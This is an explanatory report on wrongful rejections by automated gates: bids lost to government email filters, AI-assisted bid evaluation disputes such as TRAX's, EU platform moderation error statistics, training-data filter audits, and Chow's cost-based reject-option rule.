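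GAO held the bidder responsible for delivering its bid. Blue Glacier's copy of its email showed that it had sent something, but not that the agency had received it. Blue Glacier argued that its bid came under the government's control when it entered the Treasury network, and such control can excuse lateness. GAO replied that a bidder relying on this exception must have given up any chance to alter its bid after its competitors' bids were in. Since the system had deleted the November message, nobody could confirm that it matched the one sent in February. GAO did not suggest that Blue Glacier had changed anything, but it held that the possibility was enough to rule out the exception.

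The missing record therefore counted against the company, although the agency had set the 30-day limit. GAO blamed the loss on Blue Glacier's failure to seek prompt confirmation. This is partly fair, since the agency had acknowledged the company's earlier question, and silence about the bid should have worried the company before 81 days had passed. But the agency could have kept the log until it awarded the contract, and a bidder has no reason to ask for the log if it doesn't know that a filter stopped its message.

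The exception would also have failed because the contracting officer had decided in February that a new bid would unduly delay the award, and Blue Glacier did not contest this.

Blue Glacier's last argument was that the agency's email system had failed systematically. GAO disagreed because five bids had arrived on time and because a filter that blocks suspect email is working properly. But another company's first email, sent before the deadline, had also gone missing. The company resent its bid in two parts shortly after the deadline, so the contract specialist, who guessed that the first email had been too large, did not ask the help desk about it. The agency therefore investigated only one of the two disappearances among the seven known bidders.

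GAO added that the agency had no duty to check its phishing filter for bids. A quick look through the quarantine on the afternoon of the deadline would probably have found Blue Glacier's bid. No evaluator read it, so nobody knows whether it would have won.

### When a bid on a government server counts as received

A court had already treated a similar loss differently. On 27 November 2012 two companies emailed revised bids to USAID, the US foreign aid agency, before a 5 pm deadline. Insight Systems sent its bid at 3:38 pm. USAID's first server accepted it at 3:41 and cleared it through the security checks but could not forward it to the next server. It signalled Insight's mail server to resend the bid, which that server did about a dozen times, but nobody at the company saw the error messages. The bid reached the contracting officer at 5:18.

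The other company, CenterScope Technologies, sent its bid at 4:39, phoned three minutes later, and learned that nothing had arrived. It sent the bid again in two parts. The technical part arrived at 4:50 and the price at 5:15. USAID rejected both companies' bids.

The judge, Allegra (2013), in *Insight Systems Corp., and CenterScope Technologies, Inc. v. The United States*, found the rejections arbitrary and contrary to law, and issued an injunction. He relied on the "government control" exception in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under this exception, an agency can consider a late bid if it meets four conditions:

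- The agency receives the bid before it awards the contract.
- Considering the bid would not unduly delay the purchase.
- The bid was "received at the Government installation designated for receipt of offers" before the deadline.
- The bid was under the government's control before the deadline.

The parties disputed the meaning of "installation". The government first argued that it meant a military post or base, then dropped that definition but still insisted that a mail server could not be an installation. Allegra found that the word covers any apparatus set up for use, and compared the server to a mail room that receives paper bids.

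The comparison is imperfect because a mail room keeps the envelope, whereas USAID's server did not store the message and kept requesting it from Insight's server. The copy that finally arrived therefore came from the bidder's own equipment. Insight's logs made tampering very implausible, and the government barely contested the question of control, but a stricter judge could have found for the agency on this point.

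CenterScope had also lost evidence, because its email provider deleted server logs after seven days. Allegra accepted its account anyway, because Insight's logs showed what had gone wrong that afternoon and an expert thought it extremely unlikely that two unrelated companies had suffered different faults at the same servers. USAID could not rebut this because it had not searched its own logs. Blue Glacier had no other bidder with better records to support its account.

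Agencies have good reasons to refuse late bids. A company that submits after its rivals has more time to improve its offer, and a fixed deadline spares the agency from judging excuses. Allegra accepted this but pointed out that the deadline exists to keep competition fair. If an agency rejects a bid because the agency's own server failed, it has fewer offers to choose from and the remaining bidders gain an unearned advantage. The risk of tampering deserves the most weight, but a strict rule adds little protection where a server log or stored copy can show what the bidder sent and when.

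GAO reads the government control exception more narrowly than the court does. In a later dispute involving the consultancy Guidehouse, GAO held that the exception does not cover electronic bids. Those bids can qualify only under a separate exception, for messages that reach the government's first server by 5 pm on the working day before the deadline. A bidder who loses at GAO can still take the complaint to court, as FAST did over its oversized email.

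GAO had denied FAST's protest in December 2014, partly because it believed that every bidder who kept trying had managed to submit a bid. The agency had told GAO of three bidders whose emails bounced. The court record showed that at least seven had reported trouble, and that the agency had accepted one bid that never reached the designated mailbox. Judge Wolski applied the government control exception and barred the agency from awarding the contract unless it considered FAST's bid. FAST had received a bounce message within minutes but had no documented contact with the contracting officer until four hours after the deadline. Wolski did not hold this against FAST because the agency had caused the problem.

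Getting a quarantined bid accepted is harder than getting a delayed one accepted, even in court. In both of these cases, the first server had finished its security checks and tried to pass the message on. Under Wolski's reasoning, a message rejected by the first server would probably fall outside the exception. Blue Glacier's email had passed through one government network before a second system blocked it, so it might have qualified if the company could have proved what the email contained.

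GAO has continued to rule against bidders whose emails were quarantined. In a case described by Craig LaChance, an editor of procurement case summaries, Guidehouse emailed each volume of its revised bid separately the day before an 8 am deadline. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's server flagged the fourth volume as a security risk, quarantined it and eventually dropped it. The agency found the company ineligible because its bid was incomplete, and GAO agreed.

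According to a summary by PubKGroup, AttainX emailed a bid to NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, before a deadline in May 2021 and received a confirmation. It wrote again a few months later, but the contract specialist had left and nobody replied. By the time AttainX reached her successor, NOAA had chosen another company. NOAA searched its email system only after AttainX protested, and found the bid in an archive, where it had been since the system quarantined it.

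GAO agreed that AttainX had pursued the matter diligently but still denied the protest, because it saw no misconduct or systemic failure. NOAA had also removed the FAR's late-bid exceptions from the solicitation. The main reasons for ruling against Blue Glacier did not apply here, because AttainX had asked for and obtained a receipt, and the agency held a copy of the original bid that it could have used to check for tampering. The remaining argument, that NOAA needed the work done quickly, is a reasonable ground for leaving an award in place, but it gives an agency little incentive to look for lost bids early.

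The court is also strict when the bidder causes the delay. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that in August 2025 the court upheld the Transportation Security Administration's rejection of a company that had changed part of its proposal after the deadline.

All these decisions apply the FAR as it read at the time. The government began a broad rewrite of the regulation in 2025, so a bidder now has to check the late-bid terms in its own solicitation. The agency may have left out the exceptions, as the NOAA case shows.

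Protests cannot show how often email filters stop bids, and appeals against benefit and insurance denials have a similar limitation. An agency could get a much better figure by searching its email quarantine for messages sent to its bid addresses around each deadline.

### AI that reads the bids

Since 2025, agencies have begun to disclose the use of AI on bids that do arrive. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, a law firm's commentary, quotes a solicitation from the Special Operations Command, the same buyer that rejected FAST's email. The command said it might use AI to summarise proposals, check whether they comply with the solicitation, and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. It reserved all final judgments for government staff. It described the tool as "an output-only system" and said "any generated report data is not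 saved".

The promise of human judgment means less without those reports. Suppose the tool wrongly reports that a bid lacks a required staffing plan, and an evaluator copies the point into her notes. The notes will then contain a false statement under her name, with nothing to show where it came from or whether she opened the bid to check. This repeats the Blue Glacier problem, except that the agency discards the record at once instead of after 30 days.

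A bidder who suspects AI use has little evidence to work with. Salient CRGT, a contractor, alleged that a Defense Department agency had let AI evaluate bids in place of its own evaluators. GAO dismissed the claim as abandoned on 5 January 2026, without deciding whether the agency had used AI or whether doing so would have been improper. Burr & Forman think the company dropped the claim for lack of information.

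National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) advises losing bidders to check the agency's explanation of its decision for signs of AI use, such as formulaic phrases and descriptions that do not match the proposal. Tired human evaluators also produce both, so these signs can justify asking whether AI was used but will rarely prove that it was.

The TRAX International dispute shows how hard the question is to settle even when an agency admits a mistake. TRAX bid about $420 million to support testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army chose the incumbent, Southwest Range Services, at about $449 million because it considered that company's proposal technically better. The Army had marked TRAX down for planning to reorganise the existing workforce by "mirroring" the range's structure. TRAX protested that its proposal used the word only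 once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that marking it down was an error.

In GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* decision of 14 May 2026, the error made no difference. The official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but did not mention it when explaining why Southwest's proposal was superior. He relied on Southwest's strengths, and the weakness fell under the less important of two technical headings. The decision did not discuss AI.

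TRAX raised that subject in the Court of Federal Claims in late July. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* reports TRAX's claim that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. TRAX argues that, given the $29.4 million price difference, removing the weakness could have changed the result. It also says the Army's records do not show whether people or software identified Southwest's strengths.

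According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army said the official who made the final choice did not use AI. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. This matters because, according to TRAX, the official simply adopted the board's findings. The Army declined to comment to Washington Technology, and the case still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the Army may have to disclose how the board worked.

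The Army's concession proves that the evaluation contained a false finding, but not that AI invented it. The word "mirroring" did appear in TRAX's proposal, and a person reading quickly could have attached it to the wrong plan. GAO also compared several of the disputed strengths with Southwest's proposal and found support for them, which suggests the whole evaluation was not fabricated. This does not rule out AI use, since a model can also draft accurate findings.

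Even if TRAX is right about the AI, software did not screen out its bid. The board assessed the proposal and rated it highly, and TRAX learned enough about the board's reasons to challenge them. An AI tool that drafts an evaluation can distort a competition, but the bidder at least receives a decision. A screening tool that marked a bid as non-compliant would keep it from the evaluators.

There is little evidence that federal agencies let AI reject bids on its own. The Special Operations Command says that its staff make the decisions, and neither Salient CRGT nor TRAX alleged an automatic disqualification. George Mason University says agencies could use AI to check compliance, but documents no case of a tool rejecting a bid by itself. Better disclosure might provide more evidence. Washington Technology quotes a lawyer's concern that few civilian agencies report AI bid evaluation as "high-impact",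 a label that brings extra safeguards under federal rules. For now, the well-documented automatic exclusions come from mail filters and size limits.

An AI compliance check could still exclude bidders in practice if officials accepted its output without reviewing it. Suppose a solicitation has 100 mandatory items and the tool wrongly reports 0.5% of them as missing, independently of one another. A fully compliant bid would then have a 39% chance of at least one false report (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If a single missing item meant rejection, about eight of 20 such bids would fail. The tool would make only about ten false reports in those 2,000 checks, and a person could check them against the bids in an afternoon.

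Omitted strengths are harder to catch than wrongly alleged weaknesses. In a hypothetical from George Mason University, an agency receives 20 proposals of several hundred pages each and gives its evaluators AI summaries organised by topic. One bidder later complains that its summary left out important technical advantages from deep in the proposal. An evaluator can check an alleged weakness against the page it refers to, but she has no page to look up for a strength the summary omits. The bidder may not notice the omission either, because the agency's explanation will simply list fewer strengths for it than for its rival.

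## Posts and web pages removed by automated filters

Social media platforms run automated filters on billions of posts, and AI developers run them on billions of web pages before training a model. In the European Union, a person whose post is removed usually has a right to an explanation and can complain. Developers don't notify people whose web pages they leave out of their training data, and those people have no way to appeal.

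### How a platform filters posts

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of that year, describes the company's main tools. Rate limits restrict accounts that act too quickly, since these are often bots. Matching software compares new text, links, images, audio and video with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes exact or near-identical copies. AI classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Depending on the result, Meta's systems leave the post up, remove it, send it to a human reviewer or demote it (show it to fewer people).

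Matching can repeat a human mistake many times. If a reviewer wrongly adds a news photograph to the list of banned images, the software will remove every copy anyone posts. A classifier can also make new mistakes, such as scoring a medical photograph as nudity.

Before launching a tool, Meta runs it on current posts without acting on the results, and human reviewers check what it would have done. After launch, Meta tracks how many users appeal and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the figures look abnormal. Tracking appeals should catch a tool that suddenly breaks, but is less likely to catch one that has always made the same mistakes, especially if few affected users appeal.

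### A small error rate across a billion posts

A post is eligible if it follows the law and the platform's rules, and removing such a post is a wrongful rejection. Suppose users upload a billion posts, of which 0.5%, or 5 million, break the rules. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly removes 0.1% of the rest. It therefore removes 4.5 million posts correctly and 995,000 wrongly. About 18% of its removals are mistakes, even though it removes only one in 1,000 of the posts that follow the rules.

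That risk adds up for frequent users. Someone who posts three times a day and never breaks a rule would have about a two-in-three chance of losing at least one post in a year, if the errors were independent.

If only 0.1% of the billion posts broke the rules, more than half of the same filter's removals would be mistakes. To reduce mistakes to 5% of removals in the original example, the filter would have to wrongly remove only about 0.024% of rule-abiding posts, a quarter of its original rate, while still catching 90% of the violations.

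According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Meta also found that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. If users produced 200 billion pieces of content, an error rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals.

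In that quarter, above 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts these shares at around 91% and 92%, respectively, at the end of June 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

### Notice of removals and reduced visibility

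An author can see that a post has disappeared, but a demoted post still looks normal to her, and she may conclude that nobody found it interesting. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* uses the term "shadow banning" for moderation that the affected person cannot detect, and connects it to newer techniques such as demotion.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, is meant to end this secrecy. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies when a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. The platform must give the author a "statement of reasons" by the date the restriction takes effect. In it, the platform must disclose whether it has removed the post, disabled access to it, demoted it or otherwise restricted its visibility.

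Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 suggest that authors make use of this notice.

| Action by Facebook | Number | Complaints | Reversed after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam removals | 10.9 million | 389,000 | 106,000 (27% of complaints) |
| Other removals of ordinary posts | 12.9 million | 1.86 million | 680,000 (36%) |
| Demotions of fact-checked misinformation | 9.0 million | 208,000 | 9,300 (4%) |
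| Other demotions | 1.2 million | 219,000 | 123,000 (56%) |

The "other demotions" covered nudity, drugs, graphic violence and similar subjects, and software made all but 26 of them. Authors complained about roughly 18% and won more than half the time, so Facebook reversed about one in ten of the demotions. Most of the 123,000 reversed demotions would probably have stayed in place if the authors had not known about them.

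These percentages are approximate because some complaints and reversals relate to earlier periods. A reversal is also not always an admission of error. Meta stresses that demoting a post does not mean it broke the rules, and the company probably demotes posts on weaker evidence than it needs for removal.

Article 17 still leaves gaps. It does not apply if the platform has no contact details for the author, or if the post is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam. A platform that mistakes a genuine post for spam may therefore send no notice, leaving the author unaware of the mistake. The complaints in the table show that Facebook does let at least some people challenge spam removals. The article also covers only restrictions imposed because a post is illegal or breaches the platform's terms, so a platform might argue that it owes no explanation when its ranking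 system merely gives a post low priority.

### What platforms report about removals and appeals

Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database that the European Commission runs (*Trading nuance for scale?*, 2025). Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must publish data on their moderation twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The first reports in a common format covered the second half of 2025.

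*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared those reports with the database for eight large platforms, which had submitted 630 million statements in the same period. The two sources should roughly agree on how many restrictions each platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and they did for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. YouTube reported nearly 30 million such restrictions on user content, but the database held about 170,000. X reported 20.9 million but had submitted none to the database.

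Platforms have separate duties to notify the author and to file a public copy, so a missing database entry does not prove that the author received no explanation. But if the database omits most removals, outsiders cannot use it to find the wrongful ones. Its data on automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their statements as fully automated, although they report extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet it had typically acted on the day the content appeared.

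The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions internally to platforms since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Many of those reversals, about 50 million in total, might never have happened without a right to complain. The 30% covers only decisions that users appealed.

A user who loses an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, cite Commission figures showing that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. They handle a tiny number of cases compared with internal appeals.

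These bodies can also lack the evidence they need. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platform cannot or will not provide the content needed for an independent review. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the Commission that Meta's own system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA.

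### What a published "accuracy" figure measures

Platforms use the EU template to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so subtracting it from 100% gives the share of removals that were wrong. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter caught. Accuracy is usually the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post up. The filter in the billion-post example has a precision of 82%, a recall of 90% and an accuracy of 99.85%.

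The filter's accuracy is high mostly because it leaves ordinary posts alone. A filter that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate, because only 0.5% of the posts break the rules. The template has no entry for the wrongful-rejection rate.

The three published figures contain a clue to how a platform tested its filter. Write *P* for precision, *R* for recall and *b* for the share of tested posts that broke the rules. If all three figures come from the same set of posts, then

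accuracy = 1 − *b*[(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

The first term in the square brackets accounts for the violations the filter missed, and the second for its wrongful removals. Solving for *b* gives the last column of this table. Trujillo and colleagues collected the other figures, which cover the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied rule-breaking share of tested posts |
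|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

The accuracy figures for YouTube and TikTok do not show which platform's filter is better. YouTube's accuracy is higher, but its stated recall means that its filter missed more than 99% of violations. TikTok's figures are consistent with a test on posts that were nearly all violations, perhaps because it tested mainly posts that its systems had already flagged. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. Snapchat may have combined results from different countries or tests.

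Platforms have also changed what they call accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) measured it by counting videos and ads that users appealed and TikTok did not reinstate, and arrived at about 94%. For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% without defining it. The lower rate for the following six months, 91.8%, may reflect only the new reporting format.

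Before that format took effect, Meta published an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate varied by language from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%.

An overall rate cannot be lower than every rate it combines, so the 4.1% must include something else, probably closed accounts. Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, many of them presumably fake, and Facebook restored fewer than 1% of all the accounts it closed. An Italian author would therefore learn little from the 4.1% about how often Facebook's software reversed its removals of posts like hers.

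The language figures do not prove that the filter works worst in Maltese, because speakers of some languages may appeal more often than others. Meta also warns that a reversal does not always mean the original decision was an error, and that some errors are never reversed.

The DSA allows this variety because it does not specify how platforms must calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, point out that a platform could base the figure on appeals, on a fresh review of sampled removals, or on a qualitative description without any measurement. A platform that uses appeals can raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer of them, without correcting any wrongful removals. A fresh review is better because it includes posts whose authors never appealed, but reviewers will miss the filter's errors if they apply the same mistaken interpretation of the rules.

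The law requires platforms to disclose how they calculated their figures but not to set a target in advance, so no published result can count as a failure. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare a maximum error rate for a defined group of posts before the period begins. They acknowledge that a platform could choose an easy target, and suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally.

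### The case for automation

Platforms cannot have a person read every upload, and a post can reach thousands of people before a moderator reviews it. Facebook's software removed 19.3 million ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, or about 107,000 a day. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of that year, 93.8% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026).

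Automation also spares people from looking at disturbing material. Once a moderator has identified an image of child abuse, matching software can remove later copies without anyone having to see the image again. Some removals for child abuse are still mistakes. Facebook restored content after 46% of complaints about removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity.

Software may also be better than the people it replaces. Meta says that in one test its latest language models beat both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. Meta also credits language models with reducing the share of nudity on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026. The second result shows that the models caught more violations, but it doesn't show whether they wrongly removed fewer posts.

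The argument is strongest for material that is easy to recognise. On Facebook, software alone made 99% of removals for spam, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Posts in the last two categories can mean something different if they are jokes or quotations, so Meta still relies on people for many of the harder decisions.

Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 in 2026. In *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, the newsletter writer Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok's EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, while the automated share of its removals rose slightly to 94.1%.

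Even at TikTok's precision of 97.6%, 105 million automated removals imply about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. The volume argument also applies less to checking removals than to checking uploads, because a second review of everything the filter removed in the billion-post example would cover only 5.5 million posts.

### Web pages left out of AI training data

AI developers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use filters to discard most of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, describes a first round of filtering that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, about 15% of the original number. Length filters removed about 103 billion documents, and symbol filters removed another 57 billion.

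Developers often apply further filters to what remains. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a model that scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Removing every document that fell below the threshold on any of the four scores reduced the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A well-written page that ends abruptly can therefore fail despite three good scores.

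Most of the removed posts and pages are probably no loss. A page is eligible if it meets the developer's criteria, such as being readable English prose, so a page with only three words is ineligible. Removing an eligible page may not harm its author either, and some authors would prefer to keep their work out of AI training. The greater risk is that a model learns less about some groups, or from their writing, because the filter rates their language or subjects as low quality.

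Researchers can measure filtering errors on web pages more easily than errors in lending or procurement, because Common Crawl keeps its archives and many developers publish their filters. Anyone with enough computing power can run the filters again and read the discarded pages. The text is usually enough to judge whether a page was eligible.

An early audit applied this approach to C4, a widely used collection of English web text that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. The researchers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without that rule and compared the two versions. They grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in groups with mainly sexual content. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and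 politics.

The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages that the researchers' software classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Some of those pages may have been obscene, so the gap alone does not prove that the removals were wrong. The researchers therefore also read a small sample of removed pages containing the words "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

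Later audits examined filters that score a page instead of looking for banned words. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions by website owners, which let them link a filter's decisions to the owners' stated roles, interests and locations. They ran ten filters on these sites and found that some "quality" filters in effect selected for particular topics, and some language filters failed to recognise English from certain parts of the world.

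*Who's In and Who's Out?* (Hong et al., 2024) is a similar study of DataComp, a benchmark for choosing images and captions to train on. DataComp's standard filter uses a model called CLIP to score how well an image fits its caption, and drops the pairs with low scores. The filter excluded material about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Software guessed who appeared in the images, so these results are less certain than results based on authors' own descriptions.

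The finding about language filters still matters because these filters can discard so many documents. *FLUX* (2026) reports what each filter removed from part of a 2025 Common Crawl archive. Language identification discarded about 156 million documents, the general quality rules another 12.6 million, and the lists of banned websites and web addresses only about 15,000. If 1% of the documents that failed the language test were in English, the language filter would have wrongly discarded about 1.6 million documents, roughly 100 times as many as the lists removed. Counts like these show which filters most need an audit, but finding the errors still requires someone to read the discarded pages.

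The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes such a check, which the developers of a cybersecurity model made before choosing their filters. They drew 1,000 random documents from their unfiltered data, had a language model label each one for text quality and relevance to cybersecurity, and compared the labels with the filters' decisions. The filters had rejected pages from two standard reference sources, the CVE catalogue of software flaws and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, so the developers dropped most of their simple rules. The language model's labels may contain errors, but a security expert could quickly confirm that those pages belonged in the data.

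Removed pages can be recovered only if someone kept the originals. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, states that the models' developers excluded every web document with a quality score below 0.8 and did not keep the raw data. Outsiders might still recover pages that came from public archives, but not pages that a developer collected itself.

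## When a model should accept, reject or abstain

A filter that drops every page scoring below 0.8 treats a page at 0.79 the same as one at 0.01. With a second cut-off, it could leave the uncertain pages between the two cut-offs for another step. The method for placing both cut-offs comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1957 was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed on cheques.

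Such a machine might read a smudged 4 as a 9, so Chow let it withhold its answer and pass the cheque on, perhaps to a person. He gave each outcome a cost, which could be in dollars, and worked out the rule with the lowest expected cost. IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints this work and Chow's 1970 sequel. Chow called a withheld answer a "reject", but at an eligibility gate it is an abstention.

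### The cost of each choice

Let *p* be the probability that a case is eligible. A wrongful rejection costs *R*, a wrongful acceptance costs *A*, and a correct decision costs nothing. A review costs *c* and always finds the truth, although real reviewers make mistakes. The gate then has three options:

- Rejecting has an expected cost of *pR*.
- Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*.
- Abstaining costs *c*.

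Rejecting has a lower expected loss than a review if *pR* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*R*. Accepting has a lower expected loss than a review if (1 − *p*)*A* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/*A*. The gate should abstain when *p* is between these two thresholds. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives them as a special case of a more general rule.

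Abstention is worthwhile only if the rejection threshold, *c*/*R*, is below the acceptance threshold, 1 − *c*/*A*, which means that *c*/*R* + *c*/*A* must be less than 1. Without reviewers, a gate should switch from rejecting to accepting at *p* = *A*/(*R* + *A*), where the two expected costs are equal. The expected cost of an automated decision is highest at this point, where it equals *RA*/(*R* + *A*). If a review costs more than this, no case is worth reviewing and a single cut-off is best, as Pietraszek (2005) also concludes in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*.

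Suppose that a review costs 20, a wrongful rejection 1,000 and a wrongful acceptance 400. The 400 might be one benefit payment. An eligible person who doesn't get it loses the same 400 and may also fall behind on rent or take out an expensive loan, which is why *R* is higher. Since *c*/*R* is 2% and *c*/*A* is 5%, the gate should reject people whose probability of being eligible is below 2%, accept those above 95% and send everyone else to a reviewer. Reviewing some cases would be worthwhile as long as each review costs less than about 286.

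If both errors cost the same, abstaining is worthwhile only when a review costs less than half as much as an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much, so the model abstains when its probability is between 20% and 80%. Whether a case is at 88% or 96% makes no difference to the decision, because both are above 80%. A benefits agency with the costs above should therefore test its model's probabilities most carefully around its thresholds of 2% and 95%.

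Reviews also take time, and the delay harms eligible applicants more than ineligible ones. If the harm of waiting is 30 for an eligible person, the rejection threshold rises only from 2% to 2.1%, but the acceptance threshold falls from 95% to about 88%. Slow reviews are therefore mainly a reason to approve more people automatically.

### Who loses under a 50% cut-off

A model that always picks the more likely answer has a single cut-off at 50%. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the model sorts them into five groups with accurate probabilities.

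| Probability of being eligible | Applicants | Eligible | 50% cut-off | Three-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | Reject | Reject |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Reject | Review |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | Reject | Review |
| 70% | 1,000 | 700 | Accept | Review |
| 98% | 4,000 | 3,920 | Accept | Accept |

The 50% cut-off rejects 530 of the 5,150 eligible people, or 10.3%, and accepts 380 ineligible ones. These errors cost 682,000. The three-way rule wrongly rejects 30 people and wrongly accepts 80. Its total cost is 122,000, including 60,000 for reviews.

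The difference is 500 eligible people whose records make them look probably ineligible. They could include someone like Buhle Sibya, who lost her South African grant over money deposited for her mother's burial, or an American worker whose employer left her wages out of its reports. The model cannot distinguish them from ineligible people with the same records, but a reviewer could ask about the deposit or the missing wages.

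Moving the single cut-off helps much less. The total cost is lowest with the cut-off at about 29%, where the gate would wrongly reject 130 people instead of 530 but would also accept 980 ineligible people. That total would be 522,000, over four times that of the three-way rule.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, which is 70% under the three-way rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines selective risk as the expected loss on those decided cases. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on these cases. Here it is 110 out of 7,000, or 1.6%, compared with 9.1% when the model decides every case by picking the more likely answer.

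A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The curve for the five groups starts with the group in which the model is most confident, and each later point adds the group with the next-highest confidence.

| Groups decided | Coverage | Selective risk | Eligible people decided | Eligible people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% group only | 30% | 1.0% | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| Add the 98% group | 70% | 1.6% | 3,950 | 30 (0.8%) |
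| Add the 10% group | 80% | 2.6% | 4,050 | 130 (3.2%) |
| Add the 70% group | 90% | 5.7% | 4,750 | 130 (2.7%) |
| Add the 40% group | 100% | 9.1% | 5,150 | 530 (10.3%) |

If reviewers work from the bottom up, their first 1,000 reviews prevent 400 errors, the next 1,000 prevent 300, and the next 1,000 prevent 100. Chow proved in 1970 that the best possible rule always has diminishing returns like these.

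He also showed that an operator can calculate the error rate from how often the model abstains at each threshold, without checking any cases. This would be useful at a gate whose rejections leave no outcome to learn from, but it works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If 30% of the people in the 10% group were eligible, a gate that rejected them all would make 200 more wrongful rejections than calculated.

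The lowest selective risk in the table is also misleading. At 30% coverage, only 1% of the model's decisions are wrong, but it rejects every eligible person whose case it decides. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that the average error rate can be low even if the model is often wrong about a type of case it seldom decides. The paper therefore measures errors separately for each true type, which here would be eligible and ineligible cases.

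The choice of denominator matters too. The 30 eligible people the model rejects are 0.6% of all eligible applicants, which is its wrongful-rejection rate. They are also 100% of the eligible applicants it decides, because the others go to reviewers, so the operator can see that the automation does nothing for eligible people except reject some of them.

Abstention can also increase inequality between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this "an insidious failure mode" because abstaining usually raises average accuracy. An operator who never checks accuracy by group could conclude that the system is working well.

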